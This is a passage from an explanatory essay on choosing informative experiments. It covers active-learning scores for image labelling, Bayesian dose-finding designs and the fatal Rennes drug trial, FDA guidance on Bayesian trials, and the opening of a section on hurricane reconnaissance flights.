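| Difference | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0 |

The averaged forecast is 50% for all three images. S is pure noise, like test C for the compound. X and Z are like test B, because the versions disagree about them.

### Scoring images by disagreement

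The last row is the expected information gain about the weights, by the identity derived for the compound. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. With K versions, and p₁ to p_K as their probabilities for the labels of one image,

BALD = H[(p₁ + … + p_K)/K] − (H[p₁] + … + H[p_K])/K,

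where H is entropy. The other side of the identity would need a million new posteriors for 100,000 images and ten labels.

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, tested the score on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images, made versions of the network by dropout, and added the ten highest-scoring images in each of 100 rounds. The table gives the number of labelled images the network needed to reach a given error rate. Every method used another 100 labelled images for tuning.

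| How the images are chosen | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 255 | 835 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Highest entropy of the averaged forecast | 165 | 355 |
| Lowest top probability in the averaged forecast | 120 | 295 |

BALD cut the labelling needed to reach a 5% error rate by 60%, and a 10% error rate by 43%. The last two rules did about as well without separating noise from disagreement, probably because MNIST contains few truly ambiguous digits, so almost all the uncertainty in a forecast comes from lack of knowledge. If the pool were full of smudges, the entropy rule would keep sending them to the expert. Houlsby and colleagues describe earlier toy demonstrations in which a rule of this kind repeatedly chose points with noisy labels.

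### Informative labels about irrelevant images

In the table of four versions, Z has the highest BALD score. If the network will only sort ordinary digits, the label for Z is wasted, much as test B was partly wasted on distinguishing two theories that predicted the same harm.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, showed that this happens systematically. Versions of a model that fit the same labelled data tend to agree near those data and diverge far from them, so the score rises towards the fringes of the pool. In their simplest test, the inputs were points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. The program started with two labelled points per class and stopped at 50 labels. The pools ranged from 100 to 100,000 points, all drawn from the same distribution, and BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew because larger pools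 contain more extreme points, which BALD picked. With 100,000 points, it did far worse than labelling at random.

They also give an extreme example that can be worked out by hand. We want to predict the values of an unknown smooth curve between 0 and 1. The noise in each reading is as large as the variation in the curve, and a reading more than a few units away gives practically no information about that interval. Ten readings at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 give half a bit each, so five bits about the curve as a whole, but practically nothing about its values between 0 and 1. As we add readings and space them further apart, the information about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about the interval goes to zero.

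Removing the irrelevant inputs first would require someone to know which ones they are before training starts. An unusual image can also be worth labelling because it shares features with the ordinary ones.

### Information about the predictions we will need

Bickford Smith and colleagues instead changed what the information is about. Let x be a candidate image with label y. Draw a second image x* at random from those the network will have to classify, and call its unknown label y*. The expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is

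EPIG(x) = average over x* of (entropy of y* now − expected entropy of y* after learning y).

This is Lindley's measure with a future label in place of the theories, so the earlier rearrangement applies again:

EPIG(x) = average of log [p(y, y*) / (p(y) p(y*))],

where the average runs over the future images and over both labels. The joint probability p(y, y*) is easy to estimate. For each version, multiply the probabilities it gives to the two labels, then average the products over the versions. No retraining is needed.

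Suppose the future images resemble X, so that the four versions give them the same probabilities as they give X. The chance that X and a future image are both 7s is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the two labels were unrelated. Learning that X is a 7 raises the predicted chance that the future image is a 7 from 50% to 82%, and the EPIG of X is 0.32 bits. The chance that Z and a future image are both 7s is exactly 0.25. A label for Z would count strongly against two of the versions, but one of the remaining two would predict a 7 for the future image and the other a 1, so the EPIG of Z is zero.

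X has an EPIG of 0.32 and a BALD score of 0.53. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) proved that EPIG can never exceed BALD. If we knew the right weights, one label would tell us nothing more about another, so a label can tell us about future labels only by telling us about the weights. EPIG measures only the part of that information about the weights that affects the predictions. Choosing the image with the highest EPIG also minimises the expected logarithmic loss on a random future image.

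The 2023 experiments compared EPIG, BALD and random labelling on several kinds of data. EPIG did much better than BALD on the points on a plane with the pool of 100,000. The experiments also used three standard classification problems, with telescope readings in two classes, satellite images in six and speech recordings in eleven. Each had a budget of 300 labels and 20 repetitions. The models were a dropout network with 100 passes and a random forest, in which each decision tree served as one version of the model. EPIG beat BALD in some combinations of problem and model and matched it in the others.

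The last set used three pools made from MNIST, again with 300 labels:

- **Curated:** 4,000 images of each digit, and the task is to recognise all ten. Random labelling is hard to beat here, because the pool looks just like the test.
- **Unbalanced:** the pool has ten times as many images of each digit from 5 to 9 as of each digit from 0 to 4, but the test has equal numbers.
- **Redundant:** the task is to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool has all ten digits in equal numbers. An expert who receives any other digit labels it "neither".

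EPIG had the highest accuracy on all three, and its lead over BALD was largest on the redundant pool, where four images in five have nothing to do with the task. (Bickford Smith and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and don't list the values.)

In those runs, the program had a set of inputs representative of the test, which seems like a large advantage. EPIG still performed strongly when the future images x* were drawn from the messy pool itself. It takes more computing time than BALD because each score requires a calculation for every pair of a version and a future image, while BALD needs only one per version.

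### How far to trust the versions

Both scores assume that the versions disagree where the network lacks knowledge and agree where only noise is left. A test from 2024 suggests that this assumption is often wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues trained networks on ten labelled MNIST digits and split the uncertainty of the forecasts into noise and lack of knowledge. They then repeated the split after training on 10,000 digits. Real noise would have remained after the extra training. With ensembles, dropout and a simple form of variational inference (bell curves learned during training), much of the supposed noise disappeared. With the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights after training, the supposed noise increased for many images. A program using these estimates would skip some images as too noisy when a label would have helped.

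A second mismatch is that BALD and EPIG measure the information expected from an exact Bayesian update, but the network learns from the new label by ordinary retraining, which may change it quite differently.

Their remedy is to train a large network, the encoder, on the unlabelled images and then freeze it. Only a small classifier on top of it has uncertain weights and learns from the labels. This also saves time because the encoder processes each image only once. The time for one round of scoring and training fell from 32 seconds to 17 on MNIST, and from 42 minutes to 29 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In a test with ImageNet photographs sorted into eleven groups, EPIG beat random labelling, BALD and six other methods. BALD was still unreliable with the frozen encoders and sometimes did no better than random labelling.

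*When, Where, How* (2026) avoids the second mismatch entirely for tabular data. Its method, EPIC, uses a network that has already been trained on other tables and takes the labelled rows as part of its input. The network learns from a new label when a row is added to that input, and its weights don't change. To evaluate a candidate row, EPIC adds it with each possible label in turn and measures how the forecasts for the target rows change. These trial updates use the same calculation as the update made once the real label is known, and EPIC doesn't need a collection of versions of the network.

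For larger networks, it is hard to get even a rough distribution over the weights. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, worked on the Laplace approximation. The width of the bell curve depends on how steeply the network's error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In a given direction, the variance is

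1 / (Nλ/σ² + 1/σ₀²),

where N is the number of training records, λ is the curvature of the average error in that direction, σ² is the variance of the noise and σ₀² is the prior variance of a weight. Storing the curvature for every pair of a million weights is out of the question, so Edeling and Coveney keep only the few directions with the highest curvature. Those are the directions that the data determine best, and their variance shrinks in proportion to N. With plenty of data, almost no uncertainty is left in the directions that the method keeps, and the intervals come out far too narrow.

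Edeling and Coveney propose dropping N from the formula, which gives the entire dataset the weight of one average record. They tested both versions on 1,030 concrete mixtures, using a network of about a million weights to predict each mixture's strength. Intervals meant to contain the true strength 90% of the time did so with only three directions under the new formula, but contained it about 60% of the time under the standard formula, even with 50 directions. The result is encouraging, but they added directions until the intervals covered 90% of some held-out mixtures and report coverage for those same mixtures, so the method may do worse on others.

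If the variance under this proposal no longer shrinks as records accumulate, the next label can hardly reduce it, so it isn't clear what an expected information gain computed from it would mean. The method gives error bars that are useful for decisions, but it has no obvious use for choosing which data to label.

It also did less well on a second kind of network, which has 1.6 million weights and writes molecules as strings of characters. Of 10,000 strings from the original network, 8,692 were valid molecules. Varying the weights along one, two and three directions under the new formula reduced the number to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435. Under the standard formula, the variations were so small that the output hardly changed. Edeling and Coveney describe this as a test of sensitivity and had not expected it to improve the predictions. In *How Science Works*, a plain-language account of the work,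 Highfield (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's made-up answers.

*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that an ensemble of networks trained on the same measurements leaves out the uncertainty in those measurements. If all the networks learn from the same error, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Naming the goal in advance

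EPIG requires the user to specify which inputs matter, and later methods require the user to specify more. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) traces the general idea of targeting a particular quantity to a 1979 paper by the statistician José Bernardo. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) builds the user's losses into EPIG by weighting each possible future label. A hospital could then give information about melanomas more weight than information about harmless moles.

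Zhu and Hainy (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Prediction in Physical Experiments*, apply the prediction goal to laboratories that have a computer simulation but can run only a few real experiments. They model a measurement as the simulator's output, plus a smooth correction for the simulator's errors, plus noise. They choose each experiment for the information it gives about the results at a list of prediction points. Earlier designs mostly aimed to estimate the simulator's settings, but a wrong setting and a faulty simulator can produce the same data, and even the best settings leave the simulator imperfect. Zhu and Hainy prove that their criterion is more robust than the usual one, the average squared prediction error, especially early on, when the model's predictions are very uncertain. The correction term also gives some protection against misspecification, since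 no setting of the simulator has to be exactly right.

The most explicit goal is to make a decision. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) presents a method called GoBOED. For each possible experiment, it simulates results, updates the posterior, and finds the lowest-cost action that satisfies a safety condition with a required probability. It then chooses the experiment that leads to the lowest average action cost. The method is amortised, meaning that a network trained in advance supplies the posteriors.

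In one of their examples, a health authority can count infections on a single day and must then set quarantine rates. It wants to keep the epidemic within its limits with 90% probability at the lowest economic cost. In another, a doctor can take one blood sample and must then find the smallest dose that reaches a target concentration with 80% probability.

| | Time with the highest EIG | Times that are nearly best for the decision |
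|---|---|---|
| Counting infections | day 5 | days 7 to 11 |
| Taking a blood sample | hour 17 | hours 15 to 23, with the lowest cost near hour 22 |

For the epidemic, the most informative day is outside the window that suits the decision. For the blood sample, the most informative time, hour 17, is inside its window, so GoBOED mainly makes scheduling more flexible. A clinic that can't take blood at hour 17 loses little by waiting until the evening.

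I would not read much into the exact days, though.

Each simulated decision uses 40 posterior samples, so a 90% condition depends on about four samples in the tail. Where no quarantine rate could satisfy the condition, Go and colleagues substituted the average cost of the cases that had a solution, so the worst epidemics barely count against a badly chosen day. GoBOED also handles only one experiment at a time, and the decision must be a convex problem, in which any local optimum is the best overall. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since scoring one day for the epidemic takes about six and a half minutes and a guided search settles in three to five steps.

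When Houlsby and colleagues introduced BALD, they argued for seeking information about the parameters instead of naming a goal, because one may not know the losses or the future inputs in advance, or may want a model that serves many purposes. The four-version example shows how naming a goal can go wrong. With ordinary digits as the goal, the expert labels X and skips Z. If the post office later wants the network to read back-to-front digits too, the label for X won't help with those, because versions 1 and 2 agree about X but disagree about Z. The label for Z, which BALD preferred, would help.

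Choosing data only to improve certain predictions can also make those predictions worse. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG, in the form used for smooth curves, ignores what new data would reveal about the model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly the curve varies. If a hyperparameter is wrong, the predictions at the target points are wrong too, and so are the EPIG scores computed from them.

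## Finding a safe dose in a first trial of a new drug

In a first trial of a cancer drug, researchers give small groups of patients increasingly high doses to find out how much people can tolerate. Treating each patient is an experiment whose result is whether a severe side effect appears within a set period. The most informative experiments can also be the most harmful. Suppose a drug comes in four doses and is equally likely to be mild or harsh.

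| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe reaction if the drug is mild | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of a severe reaction if it is harsh | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Averaged forecast | 7.5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

A patient on dose 4 provides about 45 times as much information as a patient on dose 1, but has a 60% chance of a severe reaction, so nobody would run a trial at that dose. Designers first set a limit on harm, then learn as much as they can within that limit.

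The trial tries to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which the true rate of severe reactions matches a target considered tolerable. Cancer trials often set this target between 20% and 35%, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019).

### The 3+3 rule

Most first trials in cancer follow a rule that needs no statistics:

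1. Give three patients the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a severe reaction, give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If one of them does, give three more patients the same dose. If none of those reacts, go up.
4. If two or more patients react at a dose, out of three or six, stop. The dose below is the answer.

If the true rate at a dose is p, the chance that the trial goes past it is

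(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

A dose that severely harms 10% of the people who take it has a 91% chance of passing. The chance falls to 60% if the dose severely harms 25%, and is still 17% if it severely harms half.

Wheeler and colleagues criticise the rule for using only the results at the current dose. It also has no target rate of severe reactions, so a team that would accept them in 20% of patients gets the same answer from the same data as a team that would accept 40%.

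### Giving the dose with the best forecast

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM) in 1990. It assumes a curve that links dose to the rate of severe reactions and updates the curve after every few patients, so a reaction at one dose changes the forecasts for every dose.

Wheeler and colleagues walk through a real example, a trial of a drug called ssHHT in patients with advanced acute myeloid leukaemia. The investigators had five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface per day, and a target rate of 33%. They worked as follows:

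1. They guessed the rate at each dose, using Chinese data on the natural form of the drug. The guesses were 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%.
2. They chose a curve with one unknown number b, its slope: rate = 1/(1 + e^−(3 + bx)). Each dose has a label x, set so that b = 1 reproduces the guesses. Every value of b is a theory, and a larger b means a milder drug.
3. They gave b an exponential prior with a mean of 1.
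4. After every three patients, they updated b with Bayes' rule and recalculated the rate at each dose.
5. The method then recommends the dose with the estimated rate closest to 33%.

The first three patients took 0.5 mg and had no severe reactions. With the prior above, Bayes' rule gives these figures for the next patients:

| Dose (mg/m² per day) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
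| Initial guess | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33% | 50% |
| Averaged forecast after three patients | 6% | 8% | 11% | 19% | 28% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 33% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 25% | 40% |

The top dose had the forecast closest to 33%, so the method recommended going straight from the lowest dose to the highest. The investigators refused and gave the next three patients 3 mg. One of them had a severe reaction. The method then recommended 5 mg, where 4 of 12 patients had severe reactions. The trial stopped after 18 patients because three more would hardly have changed the estimate. The final estimate for 5 mg was 36%, so the investigators chose that dose. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that the 3+3 rule would have treated nine patients below 5 mg instead of six, and at most six at 5 mg instead of twelve.

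### Limiting the chance of an overdose

The last row of the table shows why the investigators were uneasy. There was a 40% chance that the top dose's true toxicity rate was above the target. The average of 28% looks acceptable, but it combines theories in which the dose is almost harmless with others in which it is far too toxic.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) based a dosing rule on this probability, called escalation with overdose control (EWOC). The next patient gets the dose at which the probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose equals a preset limit, often 25%, rather than the dose with the best average forecast. If the trial uses a fixed list of doses, the patient gets the highest one within the limit. In the leukaemia trial, a 25% limit excludes 6 mg, and 5 mg is almost exactly at the limit. The investigators chose 3 mg by judgement, which is well within it.

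The limit also reflects how much worse it is to give too high a dose than too low a dose. If each milligram above the maximum tolerated dose is three times as bad as each milligram below it, the dose with the lowest expected loss has a 25% chance of being too high. If each milligram above is nine times as bad, the limit should be 10%.

The logistic regression model that Neuenschwander and colleagues published in 2008 applies the limit to each dose on the list. *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* gives its formula:

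log-odds of a severe reaction at dose d = log α₁ + α₂ log(d/d*).

Here d* is the dose that the team expects to be the maximum tolerated one, and α₁ is the odds of a reaction at that dose. The prior for α₁ has a mean of ½, which corresponds to a rate of one third. The second unknown, α₂, controls how steeply toxicity rises with dose. The team divides the possible reaction rates into three bands (too low, on target and too high) and calculates the probability that the rate at each dose falls in each band. It excludes any dose whose probability of a too-high rate reaches the limit, then considers the rest. In *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a recent Pfizer trial of an antibody for breast, ovarian and endometrial cancer, new patients could receive a dose only if its overdose risk was below 25%. The Pfizer team also looked at laboratory results and drug levels in the blood before raising the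 dose.

The limit makes decisions depend on the amount of evidence as well as the observed rate. In an example with a single dose, the prior is uniform, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, and a rate above one third counts as an overdose.

| Severe reactions | Observed rate | Averaged forecast for the next patient | Chance that the true rate exceeds one third |
|---|---|---|---|
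| 1 in 6 | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| 2 in 12 | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| 4 in 24 | 17% | 19% | 5% |

After one reaction in six patients, a 25% limit rules out a higher dose, because a higher dose is presumably at least as toxic as the current one. Strictly applied, the limit rules out the current dose too. Under the 3+3 rule, the dose would go up at this point. After two reactions in twelve patients, the 25% limit allows a higher dose if the model's figure for that dose is also below 25%.

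With a uniform prior and one reaction in six people, the chance that the reaction rate exceeds one third is 26%. This equals the chance of at most one success in seven independent trials, each with a one-in-three chance of success: (2/3)⁷ + 7 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁶ = 0.263.

The harm threshold in the compound example applied to the averaged chance of harm. By that standard, both one in six and two in twelve would be acceptable, since their averages of 25% and 21% are below one third. The overdose limit instead applies to the probability that the average is much too low.

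Some teams start with a strict limit and relax it as the trial goes on. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) describes a problem with this approach that does not occur with a fixed limit. If the limit rises regardless of how patients respond, the increase can outweigh the evidence from a severe reaction, and the next patient gets a higher dose than the one who was just harmed.

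### How often the designs find the right dose

Mozgunov and Jaki (2017), in *An information-theoretic approach for selecting arms in clinical trials*, simulated trials with seven doses, up to 20 patients and a target of 25%. They didn't include the 3+3 rule, but the formula for passing a dose is enough to work out its results exactly. The table covers three patterns of toxicity:

- **Gentle:** the rate rises slowly from 6% to 40%, and the fifth dose is right.
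- **Steep:** it rises from 10% to 82%, and the third dose is right.
- **Cliff:** it is 15%, then 20%, then jumps to 50%, and the second dose is right.

| Design | Right dose chosen (gentle, steep, cliff) | Too high a dose chosen | Severe reactions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 20%, 22%, 48% | 12%, 19%, 10% | 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 |
| CRM | 27%, 29%, 38% | 28%, 26%, 21% | 4.4, 4.8, 5.1 |
| EWOC | 20%, 24%, 26% | 14%, 18%, 12% | 3.8, 3.3, 3.6 |

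No design finds the right dose even half the time, mostly because the sample is small. Mozgunov and Jaki calculated that, even if each patient's reaction to every dose were known, one could find the right dose 32%, 30% and 58% of the time.

CRM finds the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule in the gentle and steep patterns, but it also causes severe reactions and recommends too high a dose more often. EWOC gives up some accuracy to avoid this. The 3+3 rule finds the right dose most often in the cliff pattern. It uses 17, 13 and 10 patients on average in the three patterns, while CRM uses about 20. The 3+3 rule gives two or three patients per trial a dose above the right one. Mozgunov and Jaki report severe reactions for the other designs, but not how many patients received too high a dose.

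Most of the literature is less favorable to the 3+3 rule. Wheeler and colleagues cite a series of comparisons in which CRM was more likely than the 3+3 rule to find the right dose and treated more patients close to it. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) say in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* that the 3+3 rule has always treated fewer patients at the best doses than its competitors. In their own simulations, a variant of the rule with faster early steps did poorly against three versions of EWOC.

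The table probably favors the 3+3 rule in two ways. Mozgunov and Jaki gave CRM and EWOC the prior guesses they had tuned for their own design, and the 25% target happens to suit the rule. If the doctors accepted severe reactions in one patient in three, the right dose in the steep pattern would be the fourth, and the 3+3 rule would choose it only 15% of the time. The team could adjust CRM or EWOC by entering the new target.

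### Valuing information near the target

Expected information gain counts a bit about a deadly dose as much as a bit about a useful one. Mozgunov and Jaki change this by weighting the entropy, so that information about rates close to the target counts for more. When they worked out the gain from this weighting for large samples, the leading term gave a simple score for each dose:

score = (r − t)² / (2r(1 − r)) × n^(2κ − 1),

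where r is the estimated rate, t is the target, n is the number of patients who have already had the dose, and κ is a setting between ½ and 1. The next patient gets the dose with the lowest score. At κ = ½ the last factor disappears. Larger values penalise doses that many patients have already tried, which pushes the trial to explore.

When two doses have estimated toxicity rates equally far from the target, the more toxic one gets the better score, which is awkward for a safety trial. With a target of 25%, an estimated rate of 15% scores 0.039 and one of 35% scores 0.022, and lower is better.

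Mozgunov and Jaki keep the design ethical in two ways. In their first-in-patient trials, they set κ to ½, so each patient gets the dose that currently looks best for patients, and no one takes a dose merely because it would be informative. They also allow a dose only if the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 45% is below a limit, which starts at 100% and falls by 3.5 points with each patient, reaching 30% after twenty. They chose a limit that tightens because the design is for trials of drug combinations and schedules, where doctors may not know which arm is more toxic, and a strict limit at the start could exclude the right arm before anyone tries it.

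Exploring can harm more patients when every dose is too toxic. With toxicity rates from 50% to 80%, Mozgunov and Jaki's design treated 14 patients on average, 8 of whom had severe reactions, while EWOC treated 6, of whom 3 had severe reactions. They reply that clinicians would often stop such a trial early based on the patients' full medical picture.

Mozgunov and Jaki's design does better than CRM when toxicity doesn't rise with dose. In one simulated scenario, the third and fourth arms were the most toxic and the fifth was the correct choice. Their design chose the fifth arm in 28% of trials, and CRM chose it in 3%. CRM recommended the last arm in 46% of trials, although that arm's toxicity rate was only 12%. Every curve in CRM rises with dose, so no amount of data can lead it to a curve that rises and then falls. A milder error in the shape of the curve does less harm. Wheeler and colleagues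 note that a one-parameter model can still reliably estimate the maximum tolerated dose when its estimates for doses far from it are wrong.

In later trials, which test whether a drug works, learning conflicts with giving patients the better treatment. Mozgunov and Jaki simulated 423 patients and four treatments, three with a response rate of 30% and one with a rate of 50%.

| How patients are assigned | Chance of detecting the better treatment | Patients who respond |
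|---|---|---|
| Equally at random | 82% | 148 |
| To maximise expected responses (a bandit method) | 43% | 198 |
| Mozgunov and Jaki, κ = 0.55 | 55% | 197 |
| Mozgunov and Jaki, κ = 0.65 | 87% | 189 |

The bandit method often assigns too few patients to the weaker treatments to show that they are weaker. Adding a modest penalty for repetition recovers nearly all of the statistical power but results in about nine fewer responses.

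### The prior and the first few patients

The leukaemia trial shows how strongly a prior can influence early dose recommendations. Three patients took 0.5 mg without severe harm, which is weak evidence about a dose twelve times as high. The recommendation to jump came mostly from the assumed curve and from the exponential prior, whose long tail covers theories in which the drug is very mild. After those three patients, more than a quarter of the probability was on theories in which even the top dose severely harms fewer than one person in twenty.

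Critics of Bayesian trials object that the safety of the first patients depends on a prior chosen before the trial. A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem. Before any data, it gives a two-in-three chance that the rate of severe reactions at a dose exceeds one third, so a 25% limit on that chance would forbid treating even the first patient. It is also equivalent to having already seen two imaginary patients, one of whom had a severe reaction. The next table shows the effect of adding a third imaginary patient to the earlier example.

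| Severe reactions | Chance of exceeding one third, uniform prior | With an extra imaginary patient who was fine | With an extra imaginary patient who reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 26% | 20% | 47% |
| 2 in 12 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 in 24 | 5% | 4% | 9% |

With six patients, the imaginary patient in the prior determines whether the dose is permitted, because an estimate of 26% is over the limit and 20% is under it. With 24 patients, all three priors permit the dose. But many first trials never treat 24 patients at one dose, so this eventual agreement is of limited help.

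The team can check how the prior affects dosing before anyone takes the drug. Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating many trials under many patterns of toxicity, and adjusting the prior until the design behaves sensibly. A team can also list every recommendation that could follow from each possible set of results in the next few groups. If the leukaemia team had done this, they would have seen the possible jump from the lowest dose to the highest. Simple rules, such as never skipping an untested dose or never raising the dose straight after a severe reaction, also limit the prior's influence. Viola, another leukaemia trial, started one dose below the team's best guess of the maximum tolerated dose. A committee of clinicians can also overrule the recommendation, as happened with ssHHT.

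The 3+3 rule has no prior to dispute, but someone still has to choose the starting dose and the size of the steps between doses. Its dosing decisions then leave out most of the evidence from the patients.

When a team tunes a prior until the dose recommendations look right, the prior no longer represents what anyone believes. A "25% chance of overdose" calculated from it is partly a safety setting, and one shouldn't expect doses with that figure to be too toxic exactly a quarter of the time.

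### The trial in Rennes

In January 2016, the first trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 killed a healthy volunteer in Rennes, France. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, mainly for nerve pain, and the research firm Biotrial ran the trial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The French medicines agency, ANSM, commissioned the official account, *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), from independent experts.

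Volunteers first took single doses of up to 100 mg. The plan was then for new groups to take a daily dose of 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 mg for ten days. In each group, six people took the drug and two took a placebo. Nobody had serious problems at doses up to 20 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer went into hospital in a serious condition. At eight the next morning, before the results of a brain scan were in, the other five took their sixth dose. The first volunteer died. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms or had abnormal scans, and two of them still had symptoms when they left hospital.

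The inquiry concluded that the drug had clearly caused the damage, although it could not establish how. It found several failures in how the trial dealt with uncertainty:

- **Nobody revised the plan.** Animal data suggested that blocking the enzyme completely would take 10 to 40 mg. In the volunteers, 5 mg was almost enough. The planned maximum of 100 mg was therefore at least 20 times the dose that seemed to work, which the committee called "absolutely excessive". The sponsor could not have known this at the start, but the committee thought it logical to review the plan once the human data came in.
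- **The steps grew at the wrong end.** Each dose was double the one before until the jump from 20 to 50 mg, where the danger was greatest.
- **The calculations used averages.** From 20 mg a day, the amount of drug in the blood rose faster than the dose, and in some people on 50 mg it was still building up on the fifth and sixth days. The doses were based on average values from a few volunteers at lower doses, and these averages hid the people who cleared the drug slowly.
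- **The timetable left no room to react.** Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes the committee as saying that the sequence of groups practically ruled out adjusting a dose when these signs emerged.

The protocol also required the trial to stop only if four of the eight people in a group had severe intolerance, and two of the eight were on placebo.

A better model of toxicity would probably not have prevented the accident, because there were almost no toxic reactions to put into it. None of the other 84 people who took the drug had a serious reaction. If we treat them as having all taken the same dose and start from a uniform prior, there is still a 43% chance that the true rate of serious reactions is above 1%. Using only the six people on 20 mg a day, the chance is 93%. A 1% risk of brain damage may be tolerable for someone with advanced cancer, but a healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit from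 the drug.

Evidence about benefit should have changed the decision to test 50 mg. If 5 mg already blocks the enzyme almost completely, a trial at 50 mg can reveal little about any dose that patients would need, so the experiment was not valuable enough to justify even a small chance of serious harm. Giving the sixth dose was a worse decision still. Biotrial did not at first think that the drug could have caused the volunteer's illness, but waiting a day for the scan would have done very little harm.

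The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS (2016), found that the data justified giving the drug to people and that the protocol did not appear to conflict with regulations. Bernard Bégaud, who led the inquiry, told the news agency AFP that the rules seemed to have been respected but that "common sense" appeared to have been neglected (Medical Xpress, 2016).

### What the FDA asks of Bayesian trials

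Regulators and trial teams have been slow to accept model-based designs. Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews in which 1.6% of first trials published between 1991 and 2006 used these designs, as did 5.4% of those from 2008 to 2014. According to Rogatko and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a proposal to use escalation with overdose control (EWOC), a model-based design, in June 2012 and imposed a variant of the 3+3 rule instead.

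The tone had changed by January 2026, when the FDA published its nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft lists CRM, the Bayesian logistic regression model and several simpler designs among the methods for finding the maximum tolerated dose. It also raises doubts about that goal, because a modern targeted drug may work as well at a much lower dose, which may then be the best one.

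Most of the draft concerns larger trials that test whether a drug works. The usual standard for these trials is at most a 2.5% chance of declaring success when the drug does nothing. A sponsor can adjust a Bayesian trial's success criterion to meet this standard. If the sponsor and the FDA agree that the prior accurately sums up the existing evidence, the trial can instead succeed when there is a high enough probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum. A sponsor could also base the criterion on the losses from approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one.

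The FDA wants sponsors who use Bayesian methods to fix and justify the prior in advance, report how many patients' worth of information it contains, and simulate what happens if it is wrong. The agency warns that results depend more on the prior when a trial is small. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) stresses these demands for justification and says the central message for sponsors goes beyond permission to use Bayesian methods.

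The draft focuses mainly on priors that borrow from earlier trials, for example from adults when the new patients are children. With such priors, the old data can overwhelm the new. One remedy is a mixture prior, which gives one weight to the earlier evidence and another to a vague alternative, and lets the new data shift the weights. Suppose an earlier trial counts as 20 patients, two of whom had severe reactions, and we give it and a uniform prior a weight of 50% each. If one of six new patients reacts, the weight on the earlier trial rises to 68%. If three of six react, it falls to 15%, and the estimated rate of severe reactions is 45%. Using the earlier trial alone as the prior would have given 19%. According to the FDA, the main difficulty with this method is choosing the starting weights.

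## Deciding where a hurricane reconnaissance aircraft should measure

Weather models are the most heavily checked probabilistic world models in daily use, because their forecasts can be compared with the actual weather every day. When a hurricane threatens the United States, forecasters also use them to decide what to measure next. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) sends a Gulfstream-IV jet to fly around the storm and release dropsondes, small instrument packages that report wind, temperature and humidity as they fall. Brennan, DeMaria and Rogers (2018) explain in *Analysis of the Impact of Synoptic Surveillance Dropsonde Observations* that the flights aim to improve the forecasts behind hurricane watches and warnings, which go out 48 and 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are expected to arrive. A jet can sample only part of the surrounding ocean in that time.

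### What an ensemble shows before take-off

Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so forecasting centres run the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with recent observations. The runs are called members, and together they form an ensemble. Each starting state is a theory, and the members are samples from the posterior. If the storm comes ashore within 50 km of a town in 15 of 50 members, the posterior predictive probability of that is about 30%. This figure is approximate because fifty samples cannot cover every possible state and all the members share the model's errors.

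The members also show which measurements matter. A hurricane drifts with the winds around it. Suppose a storm is heading northwest across the Gulf. In members with a stronger southerly wind ahead of it, the storm turns north early and hits Florida, and in the others it reaches Louisiana. Measuring that wind would help forecasters tell which members are more likely to be right.

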